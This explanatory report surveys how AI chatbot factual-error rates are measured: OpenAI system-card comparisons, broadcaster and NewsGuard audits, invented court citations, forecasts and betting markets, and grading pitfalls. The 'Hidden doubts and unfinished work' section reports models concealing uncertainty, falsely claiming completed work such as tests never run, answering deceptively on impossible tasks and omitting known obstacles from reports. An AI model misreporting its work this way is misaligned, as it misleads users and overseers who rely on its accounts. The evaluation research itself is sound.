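In 2026 OpenAI also began to publish results on conversations selected because something had gone wrong in them. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), it collected ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model, and removed identifying details. OpenAI measured how often a new model made any factual error in the same conversation, and how often it repeated the flagged one. The flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the flagged ones significantly less often.

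This kind of test can make a newer model look better than an older one even when it isn't. Two equally accurate models might each get 10 questions in 100 wrong, but mostly different ones. If users flag the older model's ten errors and the company retests both models on those questions, the older model may fail all ten and the newer one only one or two. How much this affects OpenAI's comparison depends on which model produced the flagged answers. If many came from GPT-5.5, a slight improvement over GPT-5.5 is weak evidence of any progress.

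A month later OpenAI reported a much larger gain for a model with the same name. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which describes the August updates to the model family, uses three sets of prompts: prompts representing fact-heavy ChatGPT conversations, conversations that users had flagged, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rates were roughly 60% lower than those of GPT-5.5 Instant on all three. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's rates were more than 60% lower on the medical, legal and financial prompts and roughly 30% lower on the others. DataNorth's *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* reports that Sol gave 68% fewer responses containing an error on the medical, legal and financial prompts, and Luna 62% fewer.

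The July and August results don't contradict each other, because they compare different models. The August version of Sol was new, and OpenAI compared it with GPT-5.5 Instant, the fast model in ChatGPT, whereas the July card used GPT-5.5. OpenAI also warns that it chose all three sets to test the models where they are most likely to hallucinate, so the error rates don't describe ordinary use.

In September, the flagged conversations showed another improvement. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the difference was particularly large at very low reasoning settings. These are OpenAI's main comparisons since August 2025:

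| Published | Newer model | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | 78% fewer responses with a major error |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | 34% fewer responses with a major error |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | 3% fewer responses with an error |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 | Slightly fewer errors |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (August version) | GPT-5.5 Instant | Error rates about 60% lower |
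| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Substantially fewer errors |

In the table, OpenAI's newer models usually made fewer errors than the models it compared them with, with reductions ranging from almost nothing to more than three-quarters. Multiplying these reductions together would not give a reliable total, because the conversations, the baselines and the definition of an error changed from one comparison to the next. A model that makes 60% fewer errors on the hardest prompts may also improve much less on easy ones.

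OpenAI runs its safety tests on the August models at their lowest reasoning setting because that covers "the vast majority of usage". If it tested hallucinations the same way, the 60% reduction came with little or no extra thinking. Astra's largest gains over its predecessor also came where it reasoned least, though models make more errors at low effort, so there may have been more errors to remove. Still, most people who use ChatGPT would have noticed an improvement in the quick answers. Longer deliberation can't explain that improvement, but better training might, including training in reasoning.

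OpenAI continued to include the test on flagged conversations through October, in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Its November launch page for the next models, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, has sections on professional work, computer use, code and cybersecurity but, unlike the page for GPT-6 Sol and Luna, none on factuality.

### Hidden doubts and unfinished work

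Most of these tests count false claims without measuring whether the model had reason to doubt them. One of OpenAI's methods, which it calls a deployment simulation, comes closer to measuring confident errors. The company takes past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this, removes the final answer, and has a new model write a replacement. Another model then uses the new model's reasoning and answer to sort the replacements into categories of bad behaviour. One category is concealed uncertainty, which presumably covers answers that leave out doubts the model had expressed in its reasoning.

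OpenAI's simulation for its July card predicted 10% less concealed uncertainty with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5, and about 30% fewer false reports of completed work. These changes are modest, and the method is imprecise. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own past conversations, the predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5. Comparing two simulations removes some of this error, but OpenAI also tested many categories without adjusting for the chance that a few would change by luck.

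False reports about a model's own work are a growing concern as people hand over longer tasks. A model may say that all the tests passed when it never ran them, a confident error that no search engine could have prevented. Training seems to help considerably. OpenAI trained GPT-5 on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do them. When the company then removed the images from questions about charts, o3 answered deceptively 87% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 9%. With broken browsing tools, the rates were 61% and 11%.

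This progress has not been steady. On a similar test with a missing search tool, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. But the two models that followed were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work, according to the highlights of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

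### Audits of news answers

The largest independent audit appeared in October 2025, when the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. According to Above the Law's *Stat(s) Of The Week* (2025), 22 public media organisations in 18 countries each put a set of 30 news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists then assessed more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) gives the main results:

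| Finding | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| At least one significant issue | 45% |
| Problem with sources | 31% |
| Factual inaccuracy | 20% |
| Missing context | 14% |

The rates for the three kinds of problem add up to 65%, so many answers had more than one. Above the Law overstated the study's findings when it said that assistants misrepresent the news 45% of the time, because an answer with every fact right but a missing or misleading source could count towards the 45%. The 20% figure is the closest to an error rate, but it includes any inaccurate answers in which the assistant expressed doubt.

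DIGIT listed some of the errors found in a smaller study that the BBC had run earlier in 2025. ChatGPT named Rishi Sunak as prime minister and Nicola Sturgeon as first minister of Scotland after both had left office. Gemini misrepresented health service guidance on vaping, and Perplexity misquoted a statement from the family of the singer Liam Payne. The two outdated answers are the kind that a model with old training data will give, however carefully it reasons, unless it searches and finds something newer.

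Other audits have used similar questions but different standards. For *NewsBench*, the company Forum AI had experts judge chatbots' answers about news, then adjusted AI judges until they agreed with the experts' consensus 86% of the time. *Introducing NewsBench* reports that about 30% of the answers contained at least one verifiable factual error, such as a wrong date, number or attribution. The share was about one in three on subjects relevant to the American midterm elections.

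A single wrong date is enough for an answer to fail NewsBench but may not be a significant inaccuracy to a journalist, so the result doesn't mean that news answers have become worse since the EBU study. The judges' mistakes could also inflate the figure. If they misjudged 14% of good answers and 14% of bad ones, a true rate of 22% would show up as 30%.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, did find that chatbots had gotten worse. It tests them with false claims that are circulating in the news. In 2024 they often declined to answer, but in 2025 they answered every prompt, and 35% of the answers were wrong. In the meantime, AI companies had connected many chatbots to web search, which gives them material for an answer even when the sources are unreliable. NewsGuard's prompts are a hard test for chatbots that search, because the results are likely to include the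 false claim.

An audit of six commercial chatbots by Stanford HAI, a research institute, points to another weakness in search, which is reliance on English-language sources. The researchers asked about stories from six of the BBC's regional services, only one of which publishes in English. Nine of the ten most-cited websites were mainly in English, and English Wikipedia was cited most. The chatbots did worse on news in Hindi. English-language sources may give different figures from the local reports in question, so a chatbot can summarise its source accurately and still get the answer wrong.

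### Asking the same question every day

Full Fact's ten-week test, published in October 2026, repeated its 22 questions every day, whereas most audits ask each question once or a few times. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The charity's staff wrote benchmark answers and marked the responses by hand on whether they were factually right, open about sources and uncertainty, up to date, consistent from day to day, and balanced on matters of public debate.

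Full Fact found that no chatbot repeated the central misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. It did find outdated facts, missing caveats, inconsistent sourcing and a handful of clearly inconsistent answers, and one model failed to give a coherent answer.

Asking a chatbot the same question every day catches errors that a single test would probably miss. If the chatbot gets the question wrong on one day in ten, an auditor who asks once has a 90% chance of seeing a right answer, but one who asks daily for ten weeks should see about seven wrong answers. Readers normally ask only once, and they can't tell whether the chatbot is wrong that day.

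The design is much weaker for measuring how common errors are. Ten weeks of daily questions amount to 1,540 answers per chatbot, but they cover only 22 subjects, so a single mistake repeated every day would make about 5% of the answers wrong. Full Fact also chose questions that matter to the public rather than a random sample of what people ask. Researchers at the Open Data Institute built CitizenQuery-UK, a separate benchmark of questions about British public services, and also found high levels of inconsistency. They recommended that chatbot answers stay close to official sources and make any uncertainty clear.

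### Invented citations in court

Some of the best-documented confident errors come from court filings, because opposing lawyers and judges look up the citations. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin has since kept a public database of decisions, from many countries, in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by an AI. It held about 120 cases in May 2025 and more than 500 by November.

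The count more than quadrupled in six months, in the same year that OpenAI reported a 78% fall in responses with a major error between o3 and gpt-5-thinking. Both can be true. The number of cases in such a database depends on much more than the models' error rate:

$$\text{recorded cases} = N \times e \times s \times d$$

Here $N$ is the number of filings that people prepare with AI, $e$ is the chance that the AI invents a citation in one of them, $s$ is the chance that nobody removes it before filing, and $d$ is the chance that somebody notices and the case reaches the database. With made-up numbers:

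| | Filings | Invented citation | Survives checking | Detected and recorded | Recorded cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 10,000 | 4% | 50% | 20% | 40 |
| Later | 100,000 | 1% | 50% | 50% | 250 |

The number of recorded cases has risen sixfold while the error rate has fallen by three-quarters. Detection probably rose in 2025, because well-publicised cases gave judges and opposing parties more reason to check citations. Courts also take months to rule, so many of the decisions concern older models.

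Better models could even raise $s$, because a lawyer who finds nine good citations in a row may not look up the tenth. A fall in the count would be just as ambiguous, since lawyers might have learned to check their filings while the models stayed the same. The database shows that invented citations still reach courts and harm clients, but nobody can calculate an error rate from it without knowing how many filings people wrote with AI.

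The same reasoning applies to users' complaints and newspaper stories. DataNorth reports OpenAI's figure of one billion people using ChatGPT each week. If each of them received just one factual answer a week, and 4.8% of those answers contained a major error, that would be 48 million answers with major errors. If the error rate then halved while the number of answers doubled, there would still be 48 million.

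### Why the audits find more errors than OpenAI does

OpenAI's 4.8% and the broadcasters' 45% appeared within three months of each other, and much of the gap comes from what each counted. OpenAI counted only major factual errors, while the broadcasters also counted poor sourcing and missing context. Counting only factual errors lowers the broadcasters' figure to 20%.

The products also differed. The broadcasters collected answers from four companies' assistants in May and June 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5. OpenAI's own figure for GPT-4o, ChatGPT's usual model at the time, was 20.6%. This is close to the broadcasters' 20%, but the match is partly luck because the broadcasters tested other companies' products and asked only about news.

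Questions about news are also harder than most, because the right answer may have changed that morning. Suppose 10% of conversations are about current events, and 20% of the answers in them contain a major error, compared with 3% of other answers. The overall error rate is then 4.7%. A broadcaster that samples only news would report a rate about four times as high as a company that samples all its traffic, even if both tested the same model by the same standard.

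Auditors and company researchers may also be studying different versions of the same chatbot. In August 2025, gpt-5-main gave more than twice as many responses with a major error as gpt-5-thinking. A year later, OpenAI gave paying users GPT-5.6 Sol and free users a new default model, apparently Luna. On fact-heavy conversations, Sol's error rate was about 40% of the old model's and Luna's was about 70%, so free users would see roughly 75% more errors than paying users. An audit of free chatbots can therefore find many more errors than a company reports for its best model, even if both are accurate.

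These differences account for most of the disagreement about how common errors are, but they don't fully explain why NewsGuard saw chatbots get worse while OpenAI saw its models improve. The results differ partly because NewsGuard plants a falsehood in the question, which few ordinary users do. But NewsGuard also found that chatbots had stopped declining to answer, and OpenAI's headline figures for ChatGPT wouldn't show such a change because they don't include how often a model says it doesn't know. A model could make fewer errors on the average question and more on questions it should have declined to answer. To find out whether that has happened, somebody would have to record right answers, wrong answers and abstentions on the same real questions over several generations of models.

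## What practitioners forecast, and how the forecasts have fared

In 2023, before reasoning models appeared, technology executives began to predict that hallucinations would soon disappear, and critics replied that they never would. Several of the deadlines have now passed. Most forecasters did not specify a test or an acceptable error rate, so a fair assessment must distinguish predictions that errors would disappear from predictions that they would become much rarer.

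### Deadlines that have passed

In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of Inflection AI, wrote on X that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied, "Bet?" Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent critic of language models, wrote that he had offered Suleyman a bet of $25,000 and had heard nothing back. Crovitz recounts the exchange in *AI gets accurate*, including Marcus's later complaint that Suleyman had defined "largely eliminated" as a model that still got things wrong 20% of the time.

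Suleyman's forecast failed if its words are taken in their ordinary sense. In November 2025, GPT-5 still answered about half of the questions in AA-Omniscience incorrectly. By the definition Marcus reported, whether the forecast held depends on the questions. On prompts representative of ChatGPT use, OpenAI found a major error in 20.6% of GPT-4o's responses but only 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's, so by August 2025 the best models were well within Suleyman's limit for everyday use.

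Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a forecast in the same month, after a computer scientist in Delhi asked him about chatbots that invent ingredients for recipes. Altman thought OpenAI would get the problem "to a much, much better place" in a year and a half or two years, or between December 2024 and June 2025, and said that "at that point we won't still talk about these" (O'Brien, 2023, *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. ‘hallucinations’ will*).

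People were still talking about hallucinations then. In April 2025, o3's results produced dozens of headlines. One forecasting question came close to testing the separate issue of whether the problem was in a much better place. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI release an LLM product or API that hallucinates 5x less* (2023) asked whether OpenAI would achieve a fivefold reduction from the original GPT-4 by 30 June 2025, and it resolved No.

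Forecasters on Metaculus shared Altman's optimism. In December 2024, with about six months left, they still gave the fivefold reduction an 80% chance, but by the end they gave it 10%. On the site's scale, a constant forecast of 50% scores zero and a perfect forecast scores 100. The community scored −85.7, about the same as a constant forecast of 72% for Yes.

GPT-5 came out five weeks after the deadline for Altman's forecast. GPT-4o gave about 4.3 times as many responses with a major error as gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI's figures did not include the original GPT-4. So for everyday questions with web access, Altman's forecast of a "much, much better place" came true only slightly late. But without the web, gpt-5-thinking's error rate on SimpleQA was only six points below o3's.

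Raza Habib, co-founder of the London start-up Humanloop, gave a shorter timeline. In April 2024 he told a conference that models are "surprisingly well calibrated" after pretraining but that training on human preferences undoes this, so developers only had to preserve what the models had already learned. When asked how long that would take, he answered "Within a year" (Royle, 2024, *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says*).

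A year later OpenAI released o3, which answered about half of SimpleQA's questions incorrectly. Habib's reasoning has held up better than his deadline, because Damani and colleagues later showed that a suitable reward can make a model's stated confidence much more accurate, though better calibration doesn't supply facts the model lacks. Habib also said that models could be useful even if the problem wasn't solved, since people already cope with search engines that return a list of links instead of an answer.

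The boldest forecast is second-hand. Marcus told the news agency AFP in 2025 that Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, had bet him "any amount of money" in 2023 that hallucinations would go away in three months. If Hoffman made that forecast, it was wrong. Marcus says he offered $100,000 and Hoffman wouldn't take the bet. The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* gives only Marcus's account.

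Gordon Crovitz, co-chief executive of NewsGuard, predicted more cautiously that 2024 would be the year when models "begin to stop" making things up, because companies and governments would pay only for trustworthy tools. His evidence included NewsGuard's own tests, in which ChatGPT and Google's Bard had spread false news claims 80% to 98% of the time. NewsGuard's figure for chatbots in 2025 was 35%, which was worse than in 2024 but looks like a large improvement on those earlier results if the tests were similar. Almost any improvement, however, would satisfy a forecast as weak as "begin to stop".

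### What the sceptics predicted

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told O'Brien in 2023, "This isn't fixable." She gave no timeframe and accepted that developers might tune models to be right more often. If fixing the problem means eliminating errors, she has been right so far. Even Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, told O'Brien that models would get things wrong at "some rate" because they are designed to predict the next word.

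Bender's explanation fits the later evidence less well. She argued that language models only ever make things up, so when their text is correct, "that is by chance". But Fable 5.2 answers 79% of AA-Omniscience's questions correctly without looking anything up, and Gemini 4 Carbon nearly always declines when it can't give the right answer. A model that was right only by chance would have no basis for choosing which questions to decline.

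She also made a less quoted prediction that even if models improved, the remaining failures would probably be harder for readers to notice "because they are more obscure". HalluHard supports this. With web search, GPT-5.2 almost stopped citing research papers that don't exist, but about half of its claims still had no support in the papers it cited. Anyone can expose an invented paper by searching for its title, but a false claim about a real paper may go unnoticed until somebody reads the paper. Axios raised a related worry in May 2026, that people might stop checking facts once AI is accurate often enough.

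Marcus also tends to predict that the problem will persist, without saying how large it will be. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reports his complaint at a December 2025 event that developers tell models not to hallucinate "and they hallucinate anyway". Instructions do not stop all errors, but they make a large difference. GPT-5-mini's error rate on SimpleQA rose from 21% to 77% when Kalai and colleagues told it that guessing carried no penalty.

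In his predictions for 2026, Marcus wrote that GPT-5 "didn't solve hallucinations" and judged that 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions about 2025 had come true. He is right about GPT-5, even if responses with a major error fell by 78%, as OpenAI reported. A forecast that a problem will remain unsolved can come true whether there is great progress or none.

The argument that errors follow from the design of language models has the same limitation. *‘Cognitive surrender’ fuels AI hallucinations* (Malinga, 2026) reports that Willy Seyama, founder of the start-up Orkestra, told a Johannesburg conference in July 2026 that false claims "are not a bug that a future update is able to remove" but a consequence of predicting the next word. He urged organisations to focus on limiting the damage, which is sensible advice at today's error rates. But DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 4 Carbon both generate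 text token by token, and their hallucination rates on the two versions of AA-Omniscience were 94% and 4%. So even if the design makes some errors unavoidable, error rates can still vary widely.

### What researchers expected in 2025

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field. Around 60% of respondents disagreed that factuality or trustworthiness would soon be solved (AAAI, 2025). The survey as a whole had 475 respondents, of whom about two-thirds were mainly in universities and 19% were in corporate research.

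Fewer people than that probably answered the question about factuality, because respondents chose which topics to comment on. Slightly over 55% of them answered the questions on reasoning. AAAI gives no number for factuality, but if the share was similar, about 260 people answered, and the 60% amounts to fewer than 160 of them.

The question also did not define "soon" or "solved". AAAI calls a system factual if it makes no false statements, so a respondent might have doubted that any system would meet that standard while still expecting errors to fall by 90%. The survey is therefore little evidence of whether researchers expected a substantial reduction.

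AAAI prepared the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were new. As evidence that the problem was far from solved, the report noted that the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered fewer than half of SimpleQA's questions correctly in December 2024. Gemini 3 Pro has since reached 71% without search, and GPT-5 has reached 95% with search. But AAAI held a follow-up discussion in July 2026, and *AAAI presidential panel* (Smith, 2026) lists among the topics why preventing false outputs "remains AI's toughest problem".

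### Betting on a "fixed" problem

On Manifold, users bet play money on questions that other users write. One user quoted Bender's "This isn't fixable" and opened two markets on whether she would prove right. By November 2025, 708 people had traded on Manifold's *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?*, and the implied probability was 8%. Leading models still invented facts in response to ordinary questions at the end of that year, so the traders were right to doubt that the problem would be fixed by then.

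In the other market, Manifold's *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2028?*, traders put the chance of a fix at 58% in November 2024, 49% in April 2025, 45% in December 2025 and 40% in February 2026.

These prices fell while the models were improving. Traders may have expected faster progress, as the forecasters on Metaculus did, or they may have lost confidence in the terms of the bet. The February price predates most of the models that scored best on AA-Omniscience in December 2026, including Fable 5.2 and the Gemini 4 family.

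Traders have argued about the word "fixed" since the markets opened. In May 2025 the creator settled one dispute by ruling on Manifold that the bet covers the whole product people use, including web search and citations. A chatbot could therefore qualify even if its underlying model still made things up without internet access.

The market's creator said that the answer would be No if they could copy somebody else's prompt and make a model hallucinate with it. But they also said that they would accept a reputable article reporting a reduction of 95% or more as enough for Yes, or a claim by OpenAI that a new model hallucinated 99% less often. Both conditions could easily hold at once, because a model with a twentieth of GPT-4's errors would still make some, and people would share the prompts that caused them. Bettors therefore have to predict partly which rule the creator will apply.

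A reduction that large would also be hard to measure. GPT-4o, a later model than the original GPT-4, was wrong on 52% of SimpleQA questions. From that starting point, a 95% reduction would leave an error rate of 2.6%, and a 99% reduction about 0.5%. But roughly 3% of SimpleQA's questions have faulty answers or similar problems, so a model that always gave true answers might miss both targets.

The creator would accept honest doubt as part of a solution, as long as the model didn't hedge everything. One trader suggested that a system that is right 80% of the time, wrong 0.1% of the time and otherwise admits ignorance would be more useful than one that is right 99% of the time and wrong 1%. Another objected that a system answering only 80% of questions would be limited to trivial ones.

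Their disagreement is about how much harm an error does. Per hundred questions, the cautious system gives 19 fewer right answers and 0.9 fewer wrong ones. It is the better choice only if a wrong answer does more than about 21 times as much harm as a right answer does good. That might be true for questions about drug doses, but probably not for trivia questions.

Smaller markets use other definitions:

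- Manifold's *AI honesty #1* asks whether models will have stopped producing "random nonsense" by 2027, such as blatant mistakes about what the user has just said. Its 44 traders put the chance at 40% in March 2026. The creator may decide the result by personal impression.
- Manifold's *[Carlini questions] SOTA AI systems still regularly "hallucinate" incorrect solutions to problems* counts only inventions "completely detached from reality", such as a citation to a book that doesn't exist, and excludes ordinary mistakes. In April 2025 the price implied a 61% chance that the best systems would still regularly do this in January 2027, and 42% for January 2030. With only six traders, these numbers mean little.
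- Manifold's *In 2028, will Gary Marcus still be able to get LLMs to* concerns glaring mistakes. For a Yes, Marcus or another critic must find three questions that an average teenager could answer and a leading chatbot fails at least half the time. Its 353 traders gave this a 43% chance in October 2025. A puzzle could meet the condition as easily as a question of fact.

### Forecasts that are still open

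The most detailed optimistic forecast is *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* (Ren and Khoja, 30 December 2025), which gives an 85% chance that hallucinations will be a "~fixed problem" by the end of 2028. The Manifold price in December 2025 was 45%.

Easier terms explain part of the gap. Ren and Khoja would count the problem as fixed if people widely agreed that AI systems connected to the internet almost never invent facts, even if experts could still trick them with specially designed prompts. They would also accept a demonstration that a model hallucinates about a hundredth as often as GPT-4. These terms came from the argument on Manifold, where a trader called AdamK, apparently Khoja, had pressed the market's creator to accept similar ones.

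Systems may already be close to this standard on short questions with web search. They were far from it on longer answers when Ren and Khoja wrote. Fan and colleagues found that, even with search, 30% of the claims they checked in Claude Opus 4.5's answers lacked a supporting source. Anyone who gives an 85% forecast therefore assumes that developers will make search work nearly as well for legal and medical explanations as it does for single facts.

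Ren and Khoja also gave an 85% chance that by the end of 2027 AI would write persuasive legal briefs "without hallucinating any cases". That wording comes from a bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the ten tasks they agreed on. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, Brundage needs to be about 91% sure of winning for the bet to be worthwhile.

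Another task is to write biographies and obituaries, like those in the *New York Times*, "without obvious hallucinations". But the overall result will be weak evidence about confident errors, because the list also includes Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries, so Brundage could lose even if AI stopped inventing facts. In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance.

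Verdicts on the two writing tasks would be more informative, though the judges will have to decide how much testing is enough. If a model invents a case in 1% of its briefs, a single brief has a 99% chance of containing no invented cases, but a set of 100 has only a 37% chance. Marcus wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (September 2026) that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero", but he is a party to the bet, and the judges will decide the outcome.

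### Who expected reasoning to help

Few of these forecasters attributed the improvement they expected to reasoning. The clearest exception is Ilya Sutskever, who spoke at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, three months after o1 appeared. An audience member asked whether reasoning models would be able to recognise and correct their own hallucinations. Sutskever said yes and called it "extremely highly plausible", according to the transcript in *Ilya在NeurIPS 2024最新演讲*. He wouldn't rule out that early reasoning models were already doing it, and added, "longer term why not?"

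Sutskever gave no date or error rate, so no result could prove him wrong yet. Models do sometimes correct themselves as he described, but in the experiments so far they have not done so reliably. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, longer thinking led Grok-3 mini to withdraw some of its wrong answers, but it led gpt-oss-20b to give more wrong answers.

Other forecasters expected different causes, or gave none:

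| Forecaster | Deadline | Cause of improvement | Errors eliminated by then? | Errors much reduced by then? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suleyman | 2025 | None given | No | In everyday use, by August 2025 |
| Altman | December 2024 to June 2025 | Models learn when users want accuracy and when creativity | No | Not fivefold, but nearly so in everyday use by August 2025 |
| Habib | April 2025 | Preserving calibration from pretraining | No | No clear sign of it |
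| Crovitz | 2024 | Customer demand and reliable news data | No | Unclear |
| Sutskever | None | Reasoning models correct themselves | – | – |
| Ren and Khoja | End of 2028 | Mainly search and citations | Still open | Still open |

The AAAI survey offered respondents six ways to improve factuality, but longer reasoning was not one of them. Respondents most often rated new neural network designs as important (73%), followed by external fact-checking tools (70%). The accompanying chapter did discuss step-by-step reasoning as a technique, including prompting a model to review its tentative conclusions for hallucinations.

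On Manifold, one trader bet against a fix by 2028 but said they would have bet the other way if the question had been about a "reasoning model". *Don't hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?* (2025), part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that one clever trick might make reasoning models much more robust, or that progress might need an idea as disruptive as the design behind today's language models.

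### What the forecasters had to gain

Suleyman, Altman and Habib all ran companies that would benefit if customers believed the problem was temporary. Marcus writes that Elon Musk's missed predictions always err in the direction that helps Musk's share price. A forecast can still be right when the speaker has such an incentive, but the incentive is a reason to give more weight to remarks that go against the speaker's interests. Altman made one such remark to the same Delhi audience, saying that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth".

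Shane Orlick, president of the marketing company Jasper AI, had less reason than some others in the industry to promise a fix. He told O'Brien that hallucinations were "an added bonus" for customers looking for ideas. He doubted that models would ever be perfect but expected them to keep getting better. His forecast has held up best of the optimistic ones from 2023, though it was also among the vaguest.

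Sceptics have interests too. Marcus champions neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logic, and complains that investment in language models leaves too little money for alternatives. He has also built much of his public reputation on pointing out the failures of language models. Crovitz, though an optimist, also had a commercial interest, since NewsGuard licenses its ratings of news sources to Microsoft for use in a chatbot.

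Marcus has offered to bet money on his views, and by his account Suleyman and Hoffman did not accept. That makes their confidence look weaker, but an executive may have other reasons to avoid a public bet with a critic. Brundage accepted a bet with Marcus on terms that favoured Marcus.

Financial pressure to reduce errors is also ambiguous evidence about whether they will fall. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book points out that a fix would be very lucrative and that many people are working on one. This could mean that somebody will soon succeed, or that the problem is unusually stubborn, since several years of such effort have not solved it.

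Overconfidence is common even among people with nothing to sell. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked his readers for 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030, including one on hallucinations. For each, they gave a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. In the example Carlini (2025) gave, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half could be right, whatever the outcome. He saw this overconfidence both in people who expected AI to take everyone's job and in people who thought language models would never be useful.

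## Measurements that would settle the question

Two questions, with the tests fixed in advance, would cover most of the disagreement among these forecasters. The first is whether confident errors on a fixed sample of real questions will fall by a stated factor by a stated date, which anyone can check by testing today's chatbots and those available in a few years. The second is how much of that fall would disappear if the models didn't reason, which requires an experiment that changes only the reasoning.

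### Choosing what to count

Test designers often keep the questions that current models get wrong. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut SimpleQA from 4,326 questions to 1,000 and, where there was a choice, favoured questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all missed. GPT-4o and two newer Claude models scored about four points lower on the new set than on the original, while o4-mini scored three points higher. Selecting questions this way, like OpenAI's use of conversations that users had flagged, makes later models look better by comparison. A random sample of users' questions avoids this problem.

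The type of question can also reverse a verdict. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained one small Llama model with each of five published methods for improving factual accuracy. One was Chen and colleagues' reward for supported claims in long answers. On biographies it hardly changed the share of claims with support, which was 34.2% after training and 35.1% before. On SimpleQA, the same training cut abstention from 81% to 41% and raised the error rate from 15% to 53%. (The rerun used a tenth of the original training steps, so it is a weak test of the full method.)

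That model nevertheless had the highest F-score of the six on SimpleQA, because it gave a few more right answers. The choice of denominator matters just as much. These figures for two models without web access follow from Haas and colleagues' results:

| Measure | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers ÷ all questions | 50.9% | 12.5% | GPT-5 |
| Wrong answers ÷ all questions | 43.7% | 21.4% | Claude Sonnet 4 |
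| Wrong answers ÷ answers given | 46.2% | 63.1% | GPT-5 |
| Wrong answers ÷ questions not answered correctly | 89.0% | 24.5% | Claude Sonnet 4 |

The second row is the best starting point for measuring the trend, since it shows how often a person who asks a question gets a false answer. But a model can lower this rate by refusing to answer, so the test also needs a minimum standard of usefulness. For example, FAITH, another method that Amatya and colleagues reran, produced the highest precision on biographies, 37.4%, but its answers contained an average of 0.6 claims, compared with 27.6 for the untrained model.

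With long answers, the tester must also choose whether to measure errors per claim or per response. The two methods gave very different results for GPT-5.5. Measuring per response is better for someone who relies on the whole answer, provided the tester also publishes the number of correct claims so readers can see whether the answers have become longer.

Testers also disagree about what counts as confident. Under Haas and colleagues' grading instructions, a response counts as incorrect if it says that Barack Obama's child may be named James and advises the user to check. The AA-Omniscience grader would count it as an abstention. Suppose a model gives 20 wrong answers per hundred questions, and its successor gives the same answers but expresses doubt about 15 of the wrong ones. The error count would stay at 20 under the first rule and fall to 5 under the second. The second rule is closer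 to what "confident error" means, but a general warning that AI can make mistakes shouldn't count as doubt about a particular claim.

Web search changes the result more than any of these choices, because models with it make almost no errors on short questions like those in SimpleQA. To measure the trend, the tester should leave search at the company's default setting, since that is what people use. The experiment on causes should be run both with and without search.

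### Faults in the test itself

Most factuality tests use a language model as the grader, and its mistakes matter more as real errors become rarer. Let $e$ be the true error rate, $s$ the share of wrong answers that the grader catches and $f$ the share of good answers that it wrongly flags. The error rate the tester sees is then:

$$e_{\text{seen}} = e\,s + (1-e)\,f$$

With $s$ at 90% and $f$ at 2%, a true error rate of 2% would be published as 3.8%, and a true rate of 1% as 2.9%. Halving the true error rate therefore lowers the published rate by less than a quarter.

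Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to undo this. People label a sample of answers to estimate $s$ and $f$, and the tester solves the equation for the true rate:

$$e = \frac{e_{\text{seen}} - f}{s - f}$$

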